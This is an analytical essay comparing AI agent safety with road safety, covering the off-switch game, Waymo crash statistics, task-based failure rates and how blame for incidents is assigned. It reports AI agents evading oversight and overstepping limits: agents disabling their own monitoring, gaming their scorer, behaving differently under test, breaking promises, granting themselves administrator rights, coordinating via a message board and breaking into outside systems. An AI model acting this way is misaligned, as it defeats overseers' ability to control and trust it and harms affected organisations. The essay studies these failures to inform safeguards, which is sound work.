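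Many methods fall between these extremes. Auditors can examine a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Engineers can duplicate critical components or prove mathematically that code meets its specification. A simple, reliable AI system can supervise a more capable one, and a system can learn when to pass a decision to a person. No single method has to be perfect, because a failure has to get through all of them to do harm. Defenders also have advantages over a deceptive model, because they can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect the deception.

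They also argue against relying on the model's own judgement. To tell a harmful request from a harmless one, a model would often need to know a lot about the user and the circumstances. Giving it that information would violate the principle of least privilege and create new opportunities for theft.

Their case depends on AI systems not becoming meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. They think this condition will likely hold, but accept that controlling a true superintelligence would be a different and much more frightening problem.

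The PocketOS case supports them, because every weakness in it had a well-known remedy, and Railway introduced one within days. The July break-in supports them less, because several layers of defence failed against agents that kept searching for a way through. Layers work best against random errors. If each of three independent layers misses one error in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if an agent has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt and is free to keep trying, its chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

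This is a reason to add a limit on attempts, and an alarm that goes off at the first few, to the methods on their list, but it does not show that the list is useless. After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They placed their view between those of computer-security specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

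### The off-switch game

A brake pedal works the same way wherever the driver is going, but a system that chooses its own actions may treat being shut down as an obstacle to its task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a small mathematical model to work out when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

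The game has one robot and one person. The robot's aim is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is not sure what that is. It has an action in mind and moves first, with three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can tell the person what it proposes and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

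Suppose a household robot finds a box of old papers and considers shredding them. It estimates a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case shredding them is worth 10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that she needs them, in which case shredding them is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. The owner knows whether she needs them.

| Option | Papers are rubbish (0.6) | Owner needs them (0.4) | Expected value |
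|---|---|---|---|
| Shred at once | 10 | −20 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 10 | 0 (she stops it) | 6 + 0 = 6 |

Asking is the best option by 6 points, because the owner's answer gives the robot information it lacks. Asking keeps the benefit if the papers are rubbish and avoids the loss if they aren't. If the owner answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

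Now suppose the robot is certain the papers are rubbish. Shredding them at once is worth 10, and asking first is also worth 10, so it gains nothing by asking. If asking has any downside, such as a minute's delay, the robot does better by shredding them without asking her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. They concluded that designers should build machines to be uncertain about their objectives. Earlier work on the same problem had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

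The result depends on several assumptions. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person, and its beliefs allow that it may be wrong. The person understands the proposal and knows what it is worth to her. Nothing is lost by asking, and the robot does exactly what it proposed. There is one person, one robot and one decision.

People also make mistakes, and these matter more when the robot is more confident. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten. For the robot that is 60% sure, asking is still worth 4.6, far more than either alternative. For a robot that is 95% sure, shredding at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 8.45, so it shreds the papers without asking. Sometimes a robot would be right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off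 switch.

The original calculations for the off-switch game with human error assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of beliefs and errors. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

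A perfectly rational person can still give the wrong answer if she knows less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers games in which the person and the robot have different information. If the box is marked "Family", the owner would sensibly keep it, but the robot may have looked inside and found only takeaway menus. It can then predict that she will wrongly stop it, so its aim of serving her gives it a reason not to ask. An agent that has read 10,000 files while its supervisor has read a summary could often be in this position.

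Learning creates another difficulty, known as the problem of fully updated deference. As the robot learns about its owner, it becomes less uncertain, and its incentive to ask shrinks towards zero. That does no harm if it has learned the right lesson. But if its designers never allowed for the possibility that old papers could matter to anyone, the robot may become certain of the wrong thing. It would then have no reason to avoid disabling its off switch when the owner needs it.

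Today's agents do not meet even the first assumption. Nobody had built the July agents to be uncertain about what people wanted. An agent trained to seek a passing score is more like a robot that is certain of its 10 points and would lose points by asking.

If the owner in the game could stop the robot from bypassing her, for example by putting the switch out of its reach, the robot would have to choose between asking her and switching itself off. Even a robot certain of 10 points would ask, since switching off is worth 0. Least privilege is meant to do the same for agents by keeping their permissions and monitoring out of their reach. Companies have not yet managed this reliably. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*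 (2026).

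## Checking whether crash statistics can show that an AI system is safe

A company that can't be sure of stopping an agent in time may argue that the agent goes wrong too rarely for this to matter. Makers of self-driving cars support similar claims with crash statistics, and Waymo's figures for its driverless taxis are now impressive. Companies can do the same calculation for agents, but its assumptions fit cars much better.

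### Harm per mile

A taxi that covers 60,000 miles a year will probably have more crashes than a private car that covers 6,000, even if the taxi driver is more careful. Researchers therefore divide the number of crashes, injuries or deaths by the distance driven. They compare the rate for self-driving cars with the rate for human drivers on similar roads, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city than in quiet ones.

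In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do.

Suppose a kettle's automatic switch fails on average once in 100 boils. The chance that it works 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a kettle does work 300 times in a row, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 boils, because a worse kettle would rarely produce such a clean record. For a failure rate F and n trials without a failure:

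(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ F ≈ 3 ÷ F

For road deaths, F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, so n is 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

The 275 million miles would show only that the cars are probably no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to support stronger claims, all with 95% confidence.

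| Claim about the self-driving cars | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their rate is no higher than the human rate, if they have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Their rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

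The distances in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The death rate from human driving also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the later improvement came from better vehicle design. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone. They recommended simulations, pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

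In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher objected that this calculation considers only a car's mileage. Because nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, the researcher preferred to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. The researcher still found the simple calculation useful for exposing exaggerated claims, since many developers have far too little evidence even under the best possible conditions.

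Before the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 laps of the test loop, or 560,000 miles, without killing anyone. By the same formula, that record could rule out only death rates above about 535 per 100 million miles, nearly 500 times the human rate.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project later became Waymo, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

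Waymo's researchers developed their comparison of its cars with human drivers in three peer-reviewed papers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), examined 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026; ADS stands for automated driving system), a review of the field, reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

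Waymo now applies the same method to all 271.3 million miles. It counts every crash in which a moving or waiting Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. The human rate comes from police records in the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights it towards the areas where its taxis drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the about 32% that drivers don't report to the police.

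On this basis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58. The reductions varied by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
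| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving only one vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and an independent study suggests that in most of them another driver runs into Waymo's car. The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund. It found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, and that reduction could be due to chance because it is based on 13 crashes.

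Companies have to report much smaller bumps than human drivers do, so Teoh and colleagues read the written accounts of 977 incidents involving several companies. They judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes.

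The comparison depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Much of the gap probably comes from Waymo's two adjustments and from the areas covered, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 would still be about half the lower figure.

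Waymo's record has other limits:

- It covers city streets that Waymo had mapped in advance, a restriction that analysts have criticised, as Quartz (2026) reports. None of the cities gets much snow.
- Nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so they had nobody inside to injure. But Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.
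- Average human driving includes drunk and distracted driving. Beating the average shows an improvement on present roads, which is different from driving as well as a sober, attentive person.
- Crash statistics miss some kinds of harm. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and such delays rarely appear in the federal data, according to The Verge Today (2026).

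Waymo says that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. The independent study covered 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, which works out to about 1.1 per 50 million. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and several methods give consistent results. Waymo's cars are very probably safer than average human drivers on the streets where they have been driving.

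### Three million clean tasks

For an agent, tasks can replace miles. To show with 95% confidence that its agent causes fewer than one serious failure per million tasks, a company would need about three million tasks without a serious failure (2.996 ÷ 0.000001). If one occurs, it would need about 4.7 million tasks in total.

Software can do this much faster than cars can. If each task takes an hour and 1,000 copies work in parallel, three million tasks take 125 days. One serious failure per million tasks may still be too many, because a company that runs ten million tasks a day would have ten such failures daily.

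Someone also has to notice the failures. A car crash leaves visible damage, but the Medicare break-in went unnoticed for weeks. If the checks catch only half of all serious failures, the company needs six million tasks with no detected serious failures to support the same claim.

The calculation relies on four further assumptions:

1. The test tasks resemble the real ones.
2. The system stays the same.
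3. Failures are independent of one another.
4. The system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

### Whether the tests resemble the work

For cars, the first assumption is reasonable within limits. A taxi that has driven around Phoenix for a year will meet much the same junctions next year. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities Waymo has not yet entered. Millions of good miles on city streets were also poor evidence of how Waymo's cars would handle closed freeway lanes. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered such lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double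 safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

Test results for other AI systems can mislead even when the job stays the same. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The test records included these prescriptions, but a doctor who needs the warning has not written one yet.

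Microsoft's early Bing chatbot went wrong for a simpler reason. It began to behave strangely in long conversations, and its developers had apparently not expected users to exchange more than a few messages with it.

General-purpose agents make this harder because customers keep inventing new tasks. Three million tests of an agent on spreadsheet work show little about how safe it will be once someone connects it to a bank account. A developer can reduce the problem by testing the agent on a random sample of the tasks customers set and limiting it to the kinds of work in that sample. That would give the agent something like an operational design domain.

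### Whether the system stays the same

Waymo's totals combine several generations of software and hardware. The company argues that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown quickly, and that splitting the data would leave too few miles per version for reliable statistics. It uses other methods to decide whether a new version is ready, including simulation and a safety case (a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk).

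An update may also fail to fix a known fault. Waymo issued a software recall in 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was investigating whether the cars were still doing this, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026).

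An agent can change more abruptly, even when its model stays the same. For example, OpenAI's July models could be far less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and supporting software that customers use, so a safety figure from one configuration would be badly wrong for another. A developer who claims one failure per million tasks needs to specify the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and test again when any of them changes substantially.

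### Whether failures are independent

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, 10 copies fail each day. If the failures are independent, the company will see between 2 and 20 on more than 99% of days, so it can hire enough staff to deal with them.

Now suppose all the failures have one shared cause, so that each day either every copy fails or none does. The average is still ten failures a day, but on about 999 days out of 1,000 no copy fails, and on the remaining day all 10,000 do.

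| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| A typical day | About 10 failures | No failures |
| The worst day in about 1,000 | About 20 failures | 10,000 failures |
| Chance of a whole year without a failure | Practically zero | About 69% |

The last row shows how badly the formula can mislead. With a shared cause, the copies succeed or fail together, so the company observes only 365 trials in its first year and would probably see no failures. If it counted 10,000 copies over 365 days as 3.65 million clean trials, it could announce a failure rate below one in a million per day, when the true rate is 1,000 times higher.

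Real fleets fall between these extremes. All of Waymo's cars shared the faults behind the November recalls, but a car could enter a closed freeway lane only if it came across one. Most cars were elsewhere at any given time, so the failures were spread out. By contrast, a trigger such as a faulty update, a change to a popular website or a malicious message sent to every customer could reach all copies of an agent in the same minute. The copies can also influence one another, as the July agents did through their message board.

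Companies can make simultaneous failures less likely by updating a few copies at a time or by using different models for different jobs. Neither precaution helps if similar training has produced the same bad behavior in every model.

### Whether the system behaves differently under test

A car can be built to detect an inspection, although a simple part such as a brake disc cannot. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during those tests. Engineers had written the software deliberately, and outsiders exposed it by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

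With AI models, nobody has to write such a program. GPT-5.5 suspected it was being tested during the reward-seeking experiments, and the July agents tried to trick their scorer after reading about their benchmark.

The experiment in which o3 had to keep a promise suggests how large the effect could be, since the late version broke its promise about ten times as often when it believed that the grader rewarded results rather than honesty. If a model believed that safety tests reward honesty and ordinary work rewards results, a tester would record a failure rate about a tenth of the real one, and running more tests would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

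At the extreme, an agent might recognise every test and behave well in all of them. Developers would then learn no more from three million clean tasks than from three. In response, they can use records of real work as tests, monitor the agent after release, and change its beliefs about the grader, as in the o3 experiment. The first two are like measuring a car's exhaust on ordinary roads.

### Learning from losses

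Road safety has improved partly because people learn from crashes. Uber's engineers learned enough from the Tempe crash to correct their software. Herzberg's death was terrible, but the crash left Uber, its regulators and the rest of the city able to act on that knowledge.

Waymo uses this kind of reasoning to answer people who want it to wait until its cars are nearly perfect. It cites a RAND study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release could prevent more harm. Each crash in such a calculation injures a limited number of people, so a fleet that crashes less often saves lives overall even while its developers are still fixing mistakes.

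The example of the 10,000 agents shows how this can fail. If each failure costs £1,000, the independent failures cost about £10,000 a day, which the company can treat as a running expense. The shared failure costs the same on average, but the company has to pay the whole £10 million on one day. A company with £5 million in reserve would go bankrupt before it could use what it had learned.

People can tolerate learning from failures only when they can survive and repair the worst one. An agent that can reach one customer's files meets that condition if there are separate backups, but one that can alter a country's payment system may not, however low its average failure rate. Before release, developers therefore need to know how much harm the worst failure could do as well as how often failures happen. The access limits described for PocketOS reduce that harm even when nobody can estimate how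 likely it is.

### Proving a system in less important work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep early losses small by trying AI out in minor work first. Their main example of gradual learning is the self-driving car. Its developers used a cycle similar to that of AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Better software allowed the cars to drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data for improving the software. But the process took more than two decades, because the developers could not safely expand the driving conditions much in each round.

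Waymo's growth fits this description. Teoh and colleagues record 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever errors have serious consequences, including for agents that book travel or deal with customers, and bad behaviour to show up at these early stages.

However, good behaviour in minor work may not predict how a system will behave with more power. An agent that has only sorted emails has had no chance to misuse administrator rights, so its clean record provides almost no evidence about what it would do with them. This problem can arise without deception, but a deceptive agent would make it worse by behaving well until it had enough access to achieve its goal.

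The o3 experiment gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's answer that deception is an engineering problem, since it revealed a tendency that ordinary test scores would not have shown. But the researchers had to retrain copies of the model to find it, and a customer who rents an agent usually can't do that. The staged approach also depends on companies being willing to wait at each stage, which is harder when a rival is moving faster.

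The argument works best if each stage includes some of the temptations of the next. Before giving the email agent administrator rights, its owner could leave a decoy password where the agent will find it and watch what the agent does. She would have to make the decoy convincing, because an agent that recognised it would know it was being tested and might behave differently.

### What crash reports and AI incident reports record

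All these calculations need a count of failures and a count of opportunities to fail. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes on public roads if automation above Level 1 was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The reports include a written account, the speed limit, the car's speed, the most serious injury, whether an airbag went off and whether anyone was in the driver's seat. NHTSA publishes the reports, although companies can black out parts of the written account.

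Teoh and colleagues found these reports useful but hard to work with. After they removed duplicates, 1,692 records became 977 incidents. The reports don't distinguish a person steering a car remotely from one who only gives it advice. Most importantly, they omit how far each company's cars have driven, and Waymo is the only major operator that publishes enough mileage for a comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, but that method can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

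*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) has to estimate the missing mileage to calculate how many incidents with injury or damage self-driving cars have per million miles in a year. For 2025, it scales up Waymo's own mileage milestones using Waymo's share of the industry. One source suggests a share of 49% and another 68%, so the industry's total by the end of 2025 could be between 250 million and almost 350 million miles. Averaging the two shares gives a total of about 300 million miles, of which about 187 million were driven in 2025.

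Reporting on other AI systems is much more limited. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. Each report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of a model. Developers don't have to report how many tasks the model completed without an incident. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news stories, so they tend to miss failures that no journalist heard about.

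The Medicare break-in shows how much information can depend on the company involved.

| | US federal crash reports | OpenAI's report of the Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the report | A crash with automation in recent use | OpenAI's search of its own past runs |
| Where it goes | NHTSA, which publishes the data | An inbox for security tips at the affected agency |
| What it records about the harm | The most serious injury, airbags and damage | Files the agent read, a list of files it obtained and a test file it wrote |
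| What the public knows about exposure | Mileage, if the company chooses to publish it | OpenAI's description of "billions" of training and evaluation runs |

A useful register of agent failures would record the model's version, its instructions and permissions, what it was trying to do, how long the failure went unnoticed and whether other copies failed the same way. It would include near misses, such as the Medicare agent's earlier failed attempt on another government body. Companies would also have to report how many tasks their agents performed, sorted by type and length, because a task can mean correcting one sentence or working unsupervised for a week.

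## Tracing the human decisions behind the harm

Incident reports can show how often a system fails, but somebody still has to work out who could have prevented the harm. The car comparison is strongest on this question. Americans have argued for a century about who is to blame for road deaths, and in that time road-safety experts have moved from looking for one culprit to examining everyone whose decisions contributed.

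### How blame for road deaths widened

In the early 1920s, American newspapers often portrayed cars as intruders that killed children in the street. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how car makers, dealers and motoring clubs campaigned to change this view. They promoted the word "jaywalker", which put some of the blame on pedestrians, and attributed many other deaths to reckless drivers. For decades afterwards, safety campaigns focused on the driver, "the nut behind the wheel".

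Meanwhile, a few researchers studied injuries instead of mistakes. Hugh DeHaven, an inventor who had survived a plane crash, examined people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He found that their survival depended on how the impact spread the force over the body and over time. In a car, likewise, a driver's mistake may cause a collision, but the manufacturer's design affects whether the steering column crushes the driver's chest.

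Ralph Nader, a lawyer, brought this argument to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), in which he accused car makers of neglecting safety features that engineers already knew how to build. In September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles. A companion law covered roads and the states' safety programmes. In 1966 about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven, five times the rate in 2013. Vehicle standards contributed to the improvement, along with seat-belt laws, drink-driving enforcement and emergency medicine.

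The new laws held manufacturers responsible for cars that turned an ordinary mistake into a death, but careless drivers were still at fault. Someone who ran a red light in 1967 was as much to blame as someone who did it in 1957.

### The 94% figure

For years, officials and companies developing self-driving cars continued the older habit of blaming only the driver by repeating that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash a "critical reason", which they assigned to a driver in 94% of cases. In its 2015 summary, NHTSA explained that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain of causes, and warned readers not to interpret it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

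Suppose a driver takes a bend too fast at dusk and hits a cyclist. The streetlight has been broken for a month, the cycle lane ends just before the bend, and the road leading up to it is wide and straight enough to encourage speeding. The critical reason for the crash would be the driver's speed, but the council could also have prevented it by mending the light or extending the lane.

The figure also misled people about how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed crashes from the same survey. It estimated that automation should largely eliminate only about a third of them, those caused by failures to perceive a hazard or by incapacity, such as falling asleep. Many of the others involved choices such as speeding, which software would avoid only if its designers programmed it to prioritise safety over a quick trip. In January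 2022 NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy publicly urged the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94% figure.

Many road-safety bodies also prefer "crash" to "accident", because they think "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen or prevented what happened. NHTSA campaigned for the change in 1997, and the *British Medical Journal* stopped using "accident" in 2001. There is some evidence that wording affects blame. Goddard and colleagues (2019) gave 999 people different versions of a news story about a driver hitting a pedestrian. Readers of a driver-focused version blamed the pedestrian less than readers of a pedestrian-focused one. The experiment changed whole sentences, so it does not show how much the word "accident" matters.

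### A list of decisions

The same wider search works for AI. Starting from the harm, an investigator can list every decision that made it possible or made it worse:

- **Training:** what the developers rewarded, and which situations they left out
- **Release:** who decided that the system was ready to act outside the laboratory, or to run at all
- **Permissions:** which tools, passwords and networks people gave it
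- **Supervision:** who was watching, and whether they could stop it
- **Disclosure:** when the company told the people affected
- **Regulation:** what the law required, and what it left to the company

For each decision, the investigator then asks who made it, what they knew at the time and what they could have done instead. What they knew matters because a risk that looks obvious after an incident may have been hard to see before it.

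| Incident | Decision and who made it | What people knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Uber's engineers left jaywalkers out of the software's predictions | Operators met jaywalkers routinely | Allow for them, as the engineers did after the crash |
| Tempe | Uber's managers put one operator in each car instead of two | The job combined watching the road with logging events | Keep two, or check the recordings regularly |
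| Tempe | Vasquez looked away from the road | Her instructions were to watch it and be ready to brake | Watch the road |
| Tempe | Arizona's officials let companies test with little oversight | Experimental cars were using public roads | Require a safety plan first |
| Medicare | OpenAI's staff gave an internal model internet access without the usual safeguards | Colleagues had seen agents get forbidden internet access in late May | Keep the safeguards, and pause any agent that a website repeatedly blocks |
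| Medicare | OpenAI's managers waited four weeks before notifying Australia | The security team had a record of the break-in | Send the preliminary findings at once |
| Medicare | US lawmakers set no federal duty to report such incidents | Companies were testing powerful models internally | Require prompt reports |

The last row relies on *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which found no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents.

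Being on the list does not imply guilt. The researchers who asked about public spending on medicine helped cause the break-in, but their question was harmless. They would share the blame only if they knew, or should have found out, that the agent might break into a website to answer it.

Ordinary car crashes had several culprits, and people often stopped looking after finding the first. *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, treats the difficulty of naming a single culprit for the Tempe crash as a sign of a profound shift in how people must assign responsibility, but the history of road safety suggests that this difficulty is not new.

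### Warnings before the July break-in

The public record of staff decisions is fuller for the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to events that OpenAI sets out in its technical report:

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm because something was probing the research network for open entry points. Staff traced this to agents in the ExploitGym evaluation, which were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
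3. On 5 July, after another alarm, staff found that agents had given themselves administrator rights on the server, and began repairing it.
4. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the evaluations.

Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first sighting to 29 July, when OpenAI found and shut down one last running version of the model. They call the events a sequence of operational failures and describe the June alert as "overridden". According to OpenAI's gentler account, the leaders of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

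That may excuse some of the individuals, who fixed the flaws they had found, but it is a weaker excuse for the company, because managers decide how teams share warnings. If a school's caretaker knows that a climbing frame is loose and the teacher on duty does not, the teacher may be blameless, but the school still had the information it needed. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

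Outsiders have checked the agents' decisions more thoroughly than the staff's. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the June decision not to stop the evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues add that METR's report did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI investigated. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, a federal agency examined Uber's staffing, rules and management.

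OpenAI's decisions about disclosure are easier to compare. On 20 July it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 29 days after its security team had documented it. One difference is that Hugging Face had already announced its breach, whereas nobody in Australia knew about the Medicare one. Buie-Moltz (2026) had argued for rapid disclosure in July, before OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

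### The dispute over "accident"

AI researchers have also argued about the word "accident". They used to divide AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises from incentives and circumstances such as competition.

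Structural risk can work in two directions. AI can change people's circumstances so that sensible people make more dangerous decisions. For instance, a country that fears AI could help an enemy find its hidden nuclear missiles may feel pressure to strike first, even if every AI system works as intended. Circumstances can also make AI more dangerous, as when a company cuts testing short to keep up with a rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

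Their main example of the second kind is the Tempe crash. They write that Uber's engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. The NTSB's final report, which came out later that year, gives more technical reasons, such as the clashing radars. The evidence for the technical reasons is better, but the two explanations are compatible, since a company under less pressure might have solved the radar problem before testing on public roads, as Uber did afterwards.

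Training or replacing a careless engineer will help if that engineer is the problem. But if the risk is structural because every company faces the same pressure, the engineer's replacement will probably make the same choice. The remedy then has to affect all the companies, for example through a common safety standard.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), machine-learning researcher David Krueger discusses existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argues that calling such a catastrophe an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable and so absolves developers who should have known better. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests villains, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects harm mainly from people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

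Several researchers replied that people get the blame for accidents all the time. Rohin Shah mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed once in 2018 and once in 2019, killing 346 people in total. People call the crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural", rather than "accident", sounded as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a man who drives with his eyes closed for a dare and accidentally goes through the front door of an IKEA. He also pointed out that the presidential commission on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame.

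Olivier Coutu agreed with Krueger and cited road safety's change of vocabulary. He thought a child who breaks a vase and calls it an accident is asking for less blame. Byrnes agreed that the word can reduce blame, since breaking a vase on purpose is worse, but thought a parent could still reply that the child should have been more careful. Rob Bensinger worried instead that "accident" sounds too minor for a catastrophe. He also doubted that "recklessness" would be better, because engineers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for someone else.

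Krueger said Shah's point was good and clarified that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. That objection is sound. His claim about the word "accident" is weaker, because his critics' examples show that people can use it without excusing anyone. Writers can avoid the problem by calling an event an accident if nobody intended it, then stating separately whether anyone was negligent.

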